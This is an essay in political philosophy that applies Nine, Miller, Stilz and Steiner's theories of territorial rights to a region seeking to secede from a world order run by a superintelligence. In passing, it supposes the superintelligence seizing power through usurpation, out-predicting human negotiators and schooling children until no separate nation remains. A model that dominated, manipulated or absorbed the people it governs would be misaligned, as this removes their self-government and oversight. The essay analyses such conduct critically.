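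*Floating Provisos and Sinking Islands* (2012) agrees that such states should receive territorial remedies but calls Nine's argument "instructively incorrect". It traces her proposal to Robert Nozick's example of a desert where every waterhole but one dries up, and the owner of the remaining one may not charge whatever he likes for water. The article instead distinguishes land from territory and defends a theory on which territorial claims can be positive-sum.

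Nine's argument covers a people that governs itself, or did so recently, and has a legitimate claim to continue. A small country that the superintelligence absorbed ten years ago might qualify, although it lost its independence to a government rather than to the sea. The coastal region might also qualify if it used to govern itself. But the proviso would entitle its people only to suitable land, not to this particular coast, so the order could satisfy it with a coast on another continent.

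A group that has never governed itself would find it harder to claim territory. For example, 100,000 people scattered across many cities might meet under the superintelligence and decide they want a country. Nine's argument, as she makes it, would give them no territory because they have not lost any.

Her proviso, as worded, could be extended. If one order holds every habitable place, its exclusive rights stop any new people from ever becoming self-governing, and self-government is one of the values that justify exclusive rights. This seems a fair use of her principle, though it goes beyond her cases. The group would still have to show that it could govern justly, which it might do without land by running schools and settling its members' disputes for several years. That would be only partial evidence, because a group whose members are scattered across many cities can't run shared infrastructure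 for them, such as a sewer system.

### Shared rivers, grids and orbits

Nine has since moved from Locke towards Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century natural lawyer who held that the world starts out open to everyone and that people need one another's agreement to take parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an attempt to address the retrospective problem. Rival groups would settle their claims by agreeing on fair terms, which doesn't require any of them to have governed already.

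In *Sharing Territories* (2022), Nine models territory on a river catchment, where groups overlap and depend on one another, rather than on walled-off land. According to Luoma's (2023) review, Nine argues that people have rights to the resources they rely on, to their homes and to the places where they lead their social lives. In a river basin or a city, they cannot respect these rights without common rules. If one country builds a hydroelectric dam, for example, farmers in the next may lose their water. The people of such an area therefore have a duty to set up shared institutions for it, even if a state border runs through it. Nine calls these areas foundational territories. Larger units such as states may not divide them and must defer to their authorities on matters that the area has to coordinate.

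Suppose the coast's river rises in mountains that the remaining order keeps. After the exit, schools and criminal courts could follow the new border, but the river would stay under one authority for the whole basin. This would help the leavers in one respect, because if 5 million people lived downstream and 1 million upstream, the leavers would be a large majority of those the authority served, although they are only 0.05% of humanity. They would have to accept limits on their own use of the river, and the order could not buy them out of the basin by offering water from elsewhere.

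An electricity grid is a less obvious case. A failure on one side of the border could black out the other, which is a reason for common rules. But a region with a solar field and enough batteries could disconnect from the grid, as it couldn't from a river basin, so a grid authority would probably be justified only while both sides stayed connected. During that time, the leavers could depend on imported power and still count as self-determining. Luoma explains that Nine measures self-determination by whether a political unit performs its particular functions, and accepts that some units depend on others.

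No one has a home in orbit to protect, but people on both sides would rely on satellites and suffer from collisions between them. Nine's work on the Arctic Ocean is a closer model than her work on rivers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that those who claim shared resources of this kind must avoid greed, leave alone what others already use, and avoid dominating one another. Under these limits, the order could keep its working satellites but not reserve every useful orbit for later. The leavers would have a claim to some of the remaining orbits.

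The limit on domination is the hardest to apply. Nine wants claimants to deliberate as equals, but 5 million people would not be the equals of a superintelligence in a negotiation, however many votes they had. The superintelligence could understand the river better than their engineers and predict which of their delegates would give way. The leavers would also have to make water law every year with the superintelligence whose rule they had left to escape.

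Luoma doubts that a new authority is always necessary, and asks why treaties or bilateral commissions would not coordinate well enough on the Great Lakes, one of Nine's examples. The leavers might ask the same question. A treaty that fixed a minimum flow of water at the border would have to be negotiated only once, and anyone with a gauge could check compliance. It would adapt badly to an unforeseen drought, and the order might break it, but a shared authority could not force a superintelligence to honor its commitments either.

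## Miller: territory shaped by a nation

On Nine's theory, leavers who have never governed themselves have little basis for a claim to land. David Miller, a political theorist at Nuffield College, Oxford, thinks nations have claims to territory because they have shaped it by living there, which a nation can do without a state of its own.

Miller's *On Nationality* (1995), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a nation as a community whose members share beliefs and commitments to one another. A nation also has a history, an active character, a connection to a particular territory, and a public culture that sets it apart from other communities. The 10 billion people under the superintelligence would not meet the last condition even if they shared a culture, because there would be no other community to set them apart from. The order therefore can't claim that humanity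 is a nation with the whole Earth as its homeland, at least until the leavers have formed a separate community.

### From living on land to governing it

Miller's argument starts with a group living in one place over generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the land shapes the group's culture while the group reshapes the land. The group's fields and towns give the land material value, and its graves and its monuments to victories and losses give it symbolic value. Miller argues that this gives the group a special tie to the land and a better claim to it than any other group has.

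This does not yet show that the group should make the law there. Miller adds that the group needs jurisdiction to maintain the value it has created, since another lawmaker could build over a battlefield or let a harbour silt up.

The theory deals well with the particularity problem. Even if the remaining order built an exact copy of the port on another continent, the leavers' grandparents would not have sailed from it, and the region's dead would not be buried on the hill behind it. So the leavers would have a reason to refuse the exchange. Miller says a group can gain a claim through material value, symbolic value or both, so the leavers might also have a claim to the idle moor, for example because a battle was fought there. On Simmons's theory, most of the moor belongs to nobody.

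Suppose the superintelligence has spent thirty years replacing the quays, draining the pasture and building the solar field. If the region's people asked for the new quays and chose the design, the superintelligence was working for them much as a foreign engineering firm might, and a country does not lose its claim to a valley by hiring such a firm to dam the river. If the superintelligence decided everything itself, the people can take little credit for the result, and their material claim covers only what remains of their older work.

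Their symbolic claim would survive better, because people can still know where the old harbour stood, and its loss may have become part of the region's history. But symbolic value is easier to invent. A surveyor can date a sea wall, whereas a movement that wants a beach could declare it sacred just before the exit talks. Looking for evidence of symbolic value in how people had lived, such as old festivals or graves, would fit Miller's account.

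The argument's last step, from value to jurisdiction, is harder to defend against a superintelligence than against an ordinary state. The order could promise to protect every grave and dredge the harbour forever, and it might do both better than the leavers. If a nation needs jurisdiction only to protect what it values, the leavers would no longer need it once the order did this for them.

Miller's account of public culture suggests an answer. A public culture includes a working agreement about how much a society should spend on infrastructure, historic buildings, the arts, sport and the natural environment. The people of the coast may one day want to replace the old lighthouse with a school, and a promise to preserve everything would take that decision away from them. This is a good reason for jurisdiction, but it rests more on a nation's interest in governing itself than on the value already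 in the land.

### Who may redraw a boundary

Miller lets individuals leave a state with their movable assets, but not with their land. He writes, "Whatever share in territorial rights we have as individuals, we gain through our tribes." A fisherman who left the order on his own could take his boat but not his shed. He could also take any processors he owned, so wealth held as compute would be easier to take out of the order than wealth held as land.

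The same rule applies to the 50,000 people in the coastal region who want to stay under the superintelligence. They could take their belongings to the remaining order, but, as under Nine's theory, they could not keep their farms out of the new territory.

Only a group can redraw a boundary, and Miller requires it to show that its claim to the land is stronger than the current possessors' claim. The group must show that it could form an independent political unit, and it must have a special relationship to the land that is separable from the wider group's. These conditions would still apply if the order permitted the group to leave, because they concern the land as well as the people.

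The independence condition requires less than Nine does, because a group can be capable of governing without ever having governed. A region that has relied on the superintelligence's courts and power grid for thirty years may have lost that capability, but it could train judges and engineers before the exit. It might also hire an AI to run the grid, as small countries already depend on foreign companies for such services. If the leavers still needed the order's AI for their courts, police and budget as well, it would be hard to call them independent.

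Separability could be a bigger obstacle, and here the leavers' rivals are other people rather than the superintelligence. Suppose the coast used to be part of a country of 60 million, and people from the inland cities also spent their summers on its beaches, learned its sea songs at school and lost relatives in its battles. If 55 million of them want to stay in the superintelligence's order, the 5 million leavers must show that they have their own tie to the coast, perhaps through a separate language or a history of self-government. Otherwise the homeland belongs to the whole nation, including those who stay.

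These conditions also help Miller answer the objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that neighbourhoods and subcultures also mix their culture with land, and so would seem to gain territorial rights. The port's fishing quarter has its own customs, but it probably couldn't run a state, and people in the rest of the port are attached to the same streets.

### An old nation and an indigenous people

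An old nation on its homeland has the strongest case. If the people of the coast have their own language and a six-century-old port, they can point to both kinds of value. But a nation is supposed to be active, and under a superintelligence that makes all the basic decisions, theirs may have decided nothing together for decades. Miller counts the Catalans and the Scots as national minorities within larger states, so a nation can survive without full independence, but both have had politics of their own. The people of the coast would have to rely on whatever they had kept up in spite of the order, such as their schools, newspapers or town meetings.

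Miller says his argument also covers indigenous peoples and other small, concentrated groups with the right connection to land. Their claims may rest more on symbolic value than a city's would, especially if they changed the land in ways that outsiders don't notice. An indigenous people of 20,000 might have trouble showing that it could form an independent unit. Partial self-government, which Miller often recommends for national minorities, could be the better remedy.

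If these 20,000 people lived inside the coastal region and had held the moor before anyone else came, they would have a claim against the leavers as well as against the order. The leavers could hardly insist on their own homeland while treating the moor as empty. The leavers would have to offer them self-government there, and perhaps a choice about whether to leave the order.

### A community united by rejecting AI rule

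The third case is a group whose members come from many countries and share only their opposition to being governed by an AI. Maguire (2023), in *Self-Determination and Secession*, gives a similar example of devout Catholics who live scattered across a country called Secularia and have no attachment to any particular part of it. They move to a sparsely populated region, become the majority and vote to secede.

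Maguire defends nationalist theories of secession but thinks this group would wrong the region's other residents. He argues that a nation's claim to secede from a liberal democracy fails, through what he calls the Alienation Defeater, if people in the territory who are not part of the nation would probably become alienated from the new state, with good reason. Persecution would be a good reason, but so would a public life that drew on an identity they could not share without serious sacrifice. Maguire thinks a religion is too narrow to be the main identity of a pluralistic state, but that a national identity can be broad enough because it absorbs features of everyone in the territory, stays open to public argument, and can coexist with other identities, as Scottish identity does with British identity.

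Opposition to AI could be just as narrow. A resident who trusts her AI doctor could learn the local language and come to love the port, but she could not join in rejecting AI without giving up something she values. Settling uninhabited land would avoid this problem at first because there would be nobody to alienate, but the problem would return when some of the settlers' children wanted AI doctors.

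Maguire is also doubtful about political groups, because their members usually want power in their existing state and value their shared culture mainly as a means to political ends. A community that farms, teaches and treats its sick without AI seems closer to Maguire's Catholics than to a political party. It would have a whole way of life, and it could not expect to win control of a superintelligence in an election.

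An old nation might leave for the same reason as this community. Maguire separates the basis of a group's right to secede from its reasons for seceding, and gives the example of a left-wing party in Quebec that wants to leave Canada because it sees Canada as a "petro-state". The party's reason is environmental, but Quebec's right to secede would come from its being a nation. Similarly, the people of the coast could leave because they object to AI rule and claim the coast because it is their homeland. The new community shares their objection but has no homeland to claim.

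A departing group could acquire a territorial claim by staying somewhere long enough, though Miller gives no number of years. Settlers could create material value within a decade by draining a marsh and building a town. Symbolic value might begin with the first funeral or bad winter. But Miller also requires a nation to have a history and a public culture, and a single generation of like-minded migrants has little of either.

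A reasonable answer, though not one Miller gives, is about two generations, or fifty to sixty years. The founders chose the place for a cause they could have pursued elsewhere. Once most of the adults had grown up there, they would have ties to the place that did not depend on the cause, and some would no longer believe in the cause. This would also weaken Maguire's objection, because people who disagreed about AI could still share an attachment to the town.

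Avery Kolers's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with nationalist ones, might allow a shorter wait. Kolers gives territorial rights to groups that share a view of what land is and why it matters, and that interact with their land in pervasive material ways. Opponents of AI might arrive with such a view, such as that people should work land by hand, and a few years of farming could provide the material interaction.

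On either theory, the group needs somewhere to live in the meantime. The order could let them settle on the moor for sixty years, or it could grant ten-year leases and move them each time one ended. With the leases, they would never build up a claim to any one place, and under Miller's theory the order has no clear obligation to let them start building one.

### Simmons's three criticisms

In *Boundaries of Authority*, Simmons rejects nationalist theories for three reasons, which Miller sets out and answers in his 2019 article. One is that nations do not really have shared cultures, because their members disagree about how to live and liberal societies all have much the same public values, such as human rights and democratic procedures.

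Miller replies that this confuses private culture with public culture. Vegans and meat-eaters can belong to the same nation because a public culture does not settle matters like diet. He also denies that liberal public cultures are all alike. The French and the Americans have different ideas of what makes a state democratic, and each nation has its own story about its origins and responsibilities. He adds that each has its own rough agreement about which public goods to pay for.

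This reply is convincing for existing countries. But a worldwide order could make Simmons right if everyone lived under the same laws and the superintelligence set every budget. The national stories would probably last longest, which is another reason leavers would have to rely on symbolic value.

Simmons's second criticism is that nationalists appeal to history but end up favouring whoever holds the land now. Miller distinguishes several cases in reply. If the conquered and the conquerors have merged into one nation, he sees no problem. For example, nobody now argues that England belongs to the Anglo-Saxons. If a conquered people survives as a minority on its historic land, he thinks it should have partial self-government there.

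The hardest case is when newcomers have driven a people off its land and built their own lives there. Miller thinks both groups have claims of the same general kind. The newcomers' descendants may owe compensation, but he does not see why first possession must outweigh everything that came later. He points to prescription, the ancient legal rule that long, uninterrupted possession can create a right. Simmons regards the rule as an administrative convenience, while Miller thinks it reflects a moral consensus about the strength of the two claims.

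Miller's position could help some people whom a superintelligence had displaced. If it moved a fishing people inland and covered their coast with solar panels, no new community would have grown up there, and the people who use the electricity may never have seen the place. The displaced group would face no rival claim of the kind that Miller weighs against first possession. The order might still object that it needs the power, but that is a different argument from having made a home there. If the order instead settled a million people on the coast, its claim would become stronger every decade.

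Miller's answer about merged peoples is more troubling in this setting. A superintelligence might teach the children of the coast so skilfully that nobody there felt separate after two generations. No nation would then be left to make a claim, even if the original takeover had been unjust. When discussing land that newcomers have settled, Miller does raise the question of which ways of changing people's identities are legitimate, and he could extend that concern to this schooling. But he does not raise it about the Anglo-Saxons, whom the Normans conquered by force, and Simmons seems right that the theory rewards a conquest that lasts.

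The third criticism concerns trapped minorities, people with a right to live in the territory who do not want its government. Miller's remedy depends on the case. A smaller nation within a larger one, such as Catalonia within Spain, can have extensive self-government. Where two groups are hostile, secession may be best, provided both resulting states can govern themselves and neither ends up with a worse minority problem. Sometimes two states could share authority over a semi-autonomous region. Miller also asks why Simmons may make compromises for an unjust world if nationalists may not.

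All of these remedies require the minority to live in one area. If the coast's 50,000 dissenters were concentrated in one town, the town could stay with the order or come under joint authority. If they were one in every hundred people on each street, there would be no area to set aside for them. They would have the ordinary rights of citizens in a liberal state and the option of moving out. Simmons argues in his 2019 reply that Miller overstates what nationalism can do about both trapped minorities and historical claims to land. He seems right about scattered minorities, although the veto he appears to give every holdout is hardly a better solution.

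### Sunlight, minerals and sites for data centres

Miller mentions a possible fourth criticism, that nationalists cannot explain why a state should have rights to control and profit from natural resources that nobody has improved. He does not refute it, but observes that Simmons's theory does not justify all of these rights either, which Simmons regards as a virtue. If the nationalist theory also turns out to justify only limited rights, Miller does not see why Simmons should count that against it.

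The concession is conditional, but the leavers could lose a great deal by it. Nobody on the coast made the sunlight that falls on the solar field. The nation did not create the material value of the copper deposit two kilometres under the pasture, and the deposit probably has no symbolic value if nobody knew it was there. The data centre may stand where it does because the seawater is cold and the ground is flat, which are also natural features. The nation did build the port, and it could claim credit if the port was what made the site useful.

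Before the superintelligence, the region's people produced only a three-hundredth of what it earns now, so very little of its income seems to come from what they did to the land.

The nation would still have some power over these resources, because Miller gives it control over how people use the land. It could stop anyone from covering the moor with panels or digging a mine under the graveyard. This right to prevent a use is different from a right to the money the use would bring in.

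If the superintelligence badly wanted the site, the nation could demand a share of the income in return for its permission, and might end up with much of the wealth that Miller's theory did not give it directly. Miller's reasons would support a nation that refused in order to protect the moor or the graves, but would give less support to one that had no objection to the panels and refused only to get a higher price.

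## Stilz: territory governed by a legitimate state

Anna Stilz thinks a state can have a right to territory without representing a nation. On her theory, the right depends on how the state governs and whether the people it governs are entitled to live where they do.

Stilz starts from Kant's argument that neighbours need a common law. Her article *Why Do States Have Territorial Rights?* (2009) adds that the citizens of a legitimate state build something together. Miller's *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* (2016) describes her example of the United States annexing Canada. Canadians never chose one another as compatriots, but over time they have worked out institutions that reflect their own priorities, and a forced merger would disrespect that.

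Stilz (2011), in *Nations, states, and territory*, calls her view the legitimate state theory. A state has rights to a territory if it meets four conditions:

- It effectively implements a system of law regulating property there.
- Its subjects have a legitimate claim to occupy the territory.
- Its law "rules in the name of the people", meaning that it secures their basic rights and gives them a part in political decisions.
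- It is not a usurper.

These conditions justify only jurisdiction. In the article's introduction, Stilz calls rights over resources and borders "parasitic" on jurisdiction and leaves them for later work.

### Testing the order against the four conditions

Stilz thinks that only states can claim jurisdiction because only they can enforce a "unitary, public, and objective criterion of rights". A superintelligence could probably regulate property better than any existing state, since it could register every plot and settle a boundary dispute in minutes. But if it decided each dispute separately, by reasoning that no human could follow, people couldn't work out beforehand whether they were allowed to build a shed, even if all its rulings were fair. To meet Stilz's condition, it would have to publish rules that people could use, and keep to them.

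The occupancy condition is also easy to meet in most places, because most people already live somewhere they have a right to be. The order would fail it, at least for a time, wherever it had driven people out and settled others in their homes.

Participation is a harder test for a superintelligence-governed order to pass. Miller notes that Stilz allows that some non-democratic governments may be consistent with self-determination. An order in which human assemblies set the aims and the superintelligence carried them out might therefore pass, even without ordinary elections. If people could only make suggestions, it would be hard to say that the order ruled in their name.

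The leavers could not complain merely because they had few votes. In 1918, Ireland had 105 of the 707 seats in the British parliament, and Miller points out that any region of England also held only a minority of them. The coastal region has 0.05% of the world's people, so its fair share of the votes would be 0.05%.

Whether the order is a usurper depends on how it came to power. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, after businessmen overthrew its government and asked for annexation. If the executives of an AI company overthrew a government and invited the superintelligence to take over, the case would look much the same.

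It is less clear whether a transfer by treaty would be usurpation. Kant held that no state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people and only that society may dispose of it. A government that signed its country over to a superintelligence without asking its citizens would be giving away something it did not own. If the citizens had approved the transfer in a fair referendum, it would be much harder to call it usurpation.

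The superintelligence might also have come to govern without anyone seizing power or agreeing to the change. Ministries could have handed it one task after another until parliament had nothing left to decide. A reasonable test, which goes beyond what Stilz says, is whether parliament could still have taken the decisions back.

### Keeping a home without making the law

If the order meets all four conditions, it has jurisdiction over the coast, and the 2011 theory gives the leavers no evident claim to take that jurisdiction away. Their occupancy rights protect their homes, so they could stay there under the law they wanted to escape, or they could emigrate.

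Permission to leave changes this only if it covers the land as well. In Miller's example, if Canada gave up its territorial rights in Quebec, the province would become land without a state, and on Kantian principles its occupants could then create one. The leavers would be in the same position if the order gave up its rights to the coast. If it released only the 5 million people, they would be free to go but would have no right to govern the coast.

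If the order fails because it is a usurper, it has no right to rule the coast, but that does not show who does. Stilz's answer comes from her reply to what she considers the most important objection to her theory.

### The annexation objection

The annexation objection is that if a state needs only to govern justly over people who are entitled to live where they are, a better-governing power could take over a just state and immediately meet that standard. Stilz's condition against usurpation forbids such a takeover, but Stilz still has to explain whom the takeover wrongs if all the citizens keep their homes and rights and get better courts. A superintelligence could offer and deliver better courts to every country on Earth.

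One possible explanation is that annexation is disrespectful. Waldron, who also develops Kant's theory, says that an imperial power could settle people's disputes, "but not in a respectful way". Miller quotes the philosopher Christopher Wellman, who thinks colonial rule implies that the people under it cannot govern themselves properly. This explanation is weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence. Colonial powers were often wrong about the people they ruled, but a superintelligence that claimed it could govern better would probably be right.

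Stilz's 2009 argument avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on Canadians being good at governing. Their institutions result from their own cooperation, which gives others a reason to leave those institutions in place even if someone else could design better ones.

This does not help when the annexed state was itself illegitimate. Miller reports that Stilz considers a hypothetical US annexation of Germany at the end of the Second World War. The Nazi state had no right to rule, so annexation could not have violated such a right. Stilz replies that the German people still had a residual claim to form a legitimate state on their territory. By "the people" she means the collective subject of a prior state, whatever its culture. They can use the claim only when that state has failed, become illegitimate or been usurped.

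On this view, a superintelligence that took over after a government collapsed and kept everyone fed would have no permanent title to the territory. It would look after the territory until the people there could form a state again. If the coastal region had been an independent country before a usurping order absorbed it, its people would hold the territory.

If the coast had been one province of a country of 60 million, the claim would belong to all 60 million together, because they were the people of the old state, and the 5 million leavers could not use it alone. A separate language might help the leavers on Miller's theory, but not on Stilz's. If the other 55 million were happy under the superintelligence, neither the order nor the leavers alone would have a right to the coast, and most of the people who shared that right would not want to use it.

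### A people after generations of AI rule

Suppose the order took power 150 years ago, so that no citizen of the old state is still alive. An existing state renews its people through laws that make children citizens at birth, but a state that has disappeared can't do this. Stilz also can't identify the old state's people by their language and songs, as a nationalist could, because she does not define a people by its culture. By contrast, when the Baltic republics regained their independence in 1991, after about fifty years, many of their older residents had been citizens before the Soviet annexation.

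Continued political cooperation might keep a people in existence. For example, the coast might have kept an elected council that the order ignored, or a school board that still ran the schools. This extends Stilz's theory, but it fits her view that peoples matter because their members have worked together politically. Without such cooperation, it is hard to see what would be left of the people once its last citizens had died.

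A new people might have formed in the meantime. Stilz's definition of a people, unlike Miller's definition of a nation, could include all of humanity, so the 10 billion subjects of a worldwide order might count as one people. If the order later became illegitimate, the residual claim could belong to humanity as a whole, of which the leavers would be a tiny part.

But Stilz describes citizens as having "freely engaged in shaping their terms of citizenship". If the superintelligence made all the laws itself, its subjects would have shared a ruler without shaping those terms. There might then be no peoples with a residual claim, because the old ones had died out and no new one had formed.

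### Groups that cannot accept the order

Stilz's later work relies less on the past. According to Miller, her 2015 article *Decolonization and Self-Determination* holds that a state's right to rule depends partly on whether a wide majority willingly affirm it. People affirm a state by doing their part, such as obeying the law and paying taxes, and by regarding its authority in the right way. They may obey a state that protects their rights and still be alienated from it, as the Irish were in the early twentieth century because of past oppression. Scots and Quebecers may be alienated only because their political priorities differ from the majority's.

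Stilz (2019), in *Territorial Sovereignty*, argues that a state has a right to rule only if it protects certain essential rights of its subjects, respects those of outsiders, and reflects its population's shared will about who should rule them and how. The test has no separate condition against usurpation. An order that seized power a century ago could therefore qualify if its people now endorsed it, and one that came to power fairly could lose its right to rule if it stopped meeting these conditions.

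In her interview with Morales-Gálvez, Stilz describes a shared will as a widely held intention to form one political association and support its institutions. People who share it can still disagree about laws and policies. She does not think democratic control is enough, because members of a permanent minority may experience majority decisions as imposed on them by others. The order therefore could not answer the leavers just by pointing out that humanity can vote to change its policies.

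Support from the other 9,995 million people would not be enough either, because Stilz also requires that dissenters have no right to an institutional alternative. In her view, a group has a claim to govern itself if it has been unable to affirm its current state over a significant period, has territorially based, representative practices that it can affirm more willingly, and can build minimally just institutions on those practices. The group does not need a common culture.

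This claim often leads only to autonomy within the existing state. But Stilz thinks a group often has a moral right to secede, even without any injustice, if nearly everyone in the territory wants to, there is no real prospect of war, and both resulting states would be viable. The larger state must then negotiate. The coast's people seem to meet this standard if 99% of them want to leave and they have working councils. Under the 2011 conditions, a legitimate order could have kept jurisdiction over the coast, but on the later view it would have to negotiate a handover. The other 50,000 people would have no veto, unlike the holdouts in Simmons's theory.

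Stilz would also require a very clear institutional proposal, especially high turnout, and either a supermajority or repeated majorities. If only 56% of the region wanted to leave, she would usually prefer a federal solution, in which the region made its own laws on some subjects and the order governed the rest.

Such a compromise would be less attractive under a superintelligence than in an ordinary state. A person who objects to being ruled by an AI may still object if it governs fewer matters. Stilz also wants international penalties for states that persistently refuse self-government to minorities, but a worldwide order has no other states to impose them, so the region would keep its autonomy only as long as the superintelligence respected it.

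Scattered groups have a weaker claim. Stilz gives the example of dispersed socialists, who could not organize a territory because, she argues, property law, zoning and the prevention of violence do not work house by house. A superintelligence might change that, since it could keep track of which law applied to each person and settle disputes between neighbours under different laws. That would weaken her reason for refusing dispersed groups. But opponents of AI rule would gain little from this arrangement, because only a superintelligence could run it.

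### Homes, newcomers and resources

In *Territorial Sovereignty*, Stilz argues that the inhabitants of a state have a basic claim to an area because of their combined occupancy rights. This claim includes the right to set up a state that governs the area. The area's history need not be free of injustice, because people can often establish occupancy rights even after an earlier dispossession. If the order had settled families on the coast fifty years ago, the leavers would probably have to let them stay.

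Stilz told Morales-Gálvez that a group's "core" territory is where its members' life plans form a dense, overlapping network. The moor and the solar field would probably fall outside the core, so the two sides would need other reasons for drawing the border around them.

The book also places a fair-use proviso on territory. A state may not exclude outsiders if their basic territorial interests persistently go unmet where they live, or if they lack a territorial base for the social, cultural, economic and political practices that matter to them. The proviso could help the scattered opponents of AI rule, who would have no claim to land under Miller's theory until they had lived somewhere for a long time. They could argue that an order that governs everywhere has left them no territorial base for a life without it.

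The proviso is about letting people in and does not by itself give them jurisdiction. But once the group had settled somewhere and organized its own councils, it could begin to meet Stilz's test for self-government. It might gain a territory this way without ever having had a homeland or a state. Stilz does not discuss such a case. The order could reply that people can live without AI in their own homes under its rule, but that reply would be weak if the group mainly wanted to make its own laws.

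The same book would limit the leavers' control of their border. Stilz holds that a state may exclude migrants whose fundamental interests are not at stake, but only if it can plausibly show that their entry would cause harm. One more family would rarely cause harm. But if one in every 2,000 people in the remaining order moved to the coast, there would be as many newcomers as leavers, and the newcomers might vote to bring the coast back under the superintelligence. The leavers could plausibly show that losing the self-government they had just gained would be a harm.

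Stilz defends a right over natural resources that is primarily one of jurisdiction rather than ownership. A state may control how people manage the resources in its territory. The leavers could therefore decide whether anyone mined the copper under the pasture, but they would need a further argument to show that all the profits were theirs.

Stilz limits even this control for resources that global systems depend on, and gives forest conservation as an example. If the moor is peat, draining it would release carbon and affect people everywhere, so the leavers would have a duty to cooperate with others in deciding its future. Who gets the data centre's chips is a question about dividing assets, since the chips are not natural resources.

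### Miller's critique

Miller calls Waldron and Stilz neo-Kantians and thinks their theories cannot explain where one state should end and another begin. Kant's argument would work in a world of islands whose inhabitants dealt only with each other. Elsewhere, people have neighbours in every direction, who have neighbours of their own. Kant rejected a world state partly because he feared a despotism that would end in "the graveyard of freedom", and partly because he thought laws lose their effect as a government extends its range. A superintelligence might remove the second reason, since it could enforce a law equally well everywhere.

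Miller thinks neo-Kantians must therefore add something to Kant to explain what is wrong with annexation. Stilz first added the cooperation of people who have shared a state, but Miller objects that this favours groups that already have a state or had one recently. If self-government were valuable only where it already existed, nobody would have had a reason to begin it, though interrupting it may be worse than preventing it from starting. Under a worldwide order that had lasted for generations, no group would have had a state recently, so the bias would work against every group that wanted to leave.

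Stilz's later emphasis on affirmation avoids this problem, but Miller thinks it turns her view into voluntarism, on which any territorially concentrated group may choose to form its own state. Kant allowed neighbours to force one another into a common state, whereas Stilz argues that alienated people have a duty to accept some reasonably just authority, though not necessarily their current one. Miller thinks this would lead to political fragmentation. Stilz replies that disaffected individuals cannot opt out and that a group must be territorially organized, but Miller points out that consent theorists such as Harry Beran set similar conditions. Maguire (2022), in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, also discusses Stilz's account under the heading of voluntarism, and argues that even the most plausible statist theory cannot rule out unilateral secession from a legitimate state.

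Miller also doubts that groups seeking independence have distinctive political values. Scots' values, for instance, differ little from those of people in northern England. He thinks national identity explains such movements better, and that neo-Kantians should at least accept it as a useful source of the trust that democracies need. The leavers could need this trust even more than existing states do, because they would no longer have a superintelligence to enforce their agreements.

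Stilz has a good reply about values, because by the time of her interview with Morales-Gálvez she required only that a group be disaffected from its present institutions and willing to govern itself through different ones. The people of the coast could want the same hospitals and schools as everyone else and still object to an AI deciding how to run them. Their nationality could help them trust one another without being the basis of their claim.

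Miller seems right that Stilz's later theory is a kind of voluntarism, but a restrained one. Alienation has to persist before it supports a claim, autonomy is often enough to satisfy the claim, and a serious risk of war can override it. Fragmentation is also a smaller danger to an order that loses 0.05% of its people than to the leavers. After the exit, a coastal town could elect its own council, remain alienated from the new government for years and ask to rejoin the superintelligence. Stilz's theory would require the leavers to take that request as seriously as they wanted the order to take their own.

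## Equal claims to natural resources

Simmons, Nine, Miller and Stilz all connect a group to a place through what its members have done or how they live there. Another tradition starts from things that nobody made, such as sunlight, copper and seawater, and holds that everyone has an equal claim to them, wherever they live. On this view, an opponent of AI rule who has never stayed long in one city would have as good a claim as a family that has fished from the port for six centuries.

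Philosophers disagree about what each person can claim. Hillel Steiner thinks it is an equal share of the value of natural resources, while Mathias Risse thinks it is an opportunity to meet basic needs. A landless group that would receive billions of dollars a year on Steiner's view might get nothing on Risse's. The political theorist Chris Armstrong argues that states do not have good title to everything inside their borders.

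### An equal share of what nature is worth

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues that people own themselves and their labour, but that everything they make comes ultimately from natural resources. A fisherman's title to his boat is therefore only as good as somebody's original title to the timber. Once people have taken all the natural resources, nobody can meet the Lockean proviso, which requires leaving enough and as good for others. Steiner concludes that owners must pay the value of the natural resources they hold into a global fund, from which everyone draws an equal share. He regards this as redress, because owners stop others from using resources they would otherwise have been free to use.

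The claim belongs to individuals everywhere, so people who left the order would keep their shares and also go on paying for what they held. Steiner's idea of nature includes oil deposits, genes and even uncrowded locations in cyberspace, but excludes whatever labour has added. The leavers would pay for the coast's sunlight, flat ground and cold seawater, but not for the quays. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* proposes a similar payment by countries, set at the competitive rent, which is the price that supply and demand would produce. What the superintelligence earns by using these resources is a separate question.

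Suppose the world's unimproved natural resources would rent for $1,000 trillion a year, and the coast's for $1 trillion. An equal share would be $100,000 per person. Each year, the 5 million leavers would pay in $1 trillion and draw out $500 billion, for a net payment of $500 billion, or less than 2% of the region's income. A landless group of 100,000 would pay nothing and receive $10 billion a year. They could rent a hundredth of the coast with that if someone were willing to lease it to them, but renting it would not give them the right to make law there.

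The payment would be much harder to make if the leavers wanted to live without AI. If they shut down the data centre and went back to producing $100 billion a year, they would owe five times their annual output. The rent depends on what others would pay for the site, and the remaining order might still want it for solar panels. To pay the rent, the leavers would probably have to lease the solar field to the superintelligence.

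Dietrich (2018), in *Natural Resources, Collective Self-Determination, and Secession*, criticizes Steiner's fund because a rich people can pay the tax and leave its resources in the ground, but a poor one may have to exploit its own to pay. Dietrich contrasts the fund with Thomas Pogge's "global resource dividend", under which a state pays part of its revenue to the global poor only if it decides to extract something. Leavers who switched off the panels would pay nothing under an equivalent rule for sunlight. If the order had ended poverty, though, Pogge's dividend might have no recipients.

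Steiner could reply that the leavers are still keeping others out of a valuable place, like someone who grows vegetables in the middle of a crowded city. This reply is good when the people outside need somewhere to live, but less persuasive when the main bidder is a superintelligence that already has thousands of similar sites. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, separates the principle that people have equal claims to natural resources from the practical rule that they should get equal shares of their monetary value. He recommends this rule unless someone finds a better one. If one buyer's plans set most land prices, that would be a good reason to look for a better rule.

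### Common ownership and basic needs

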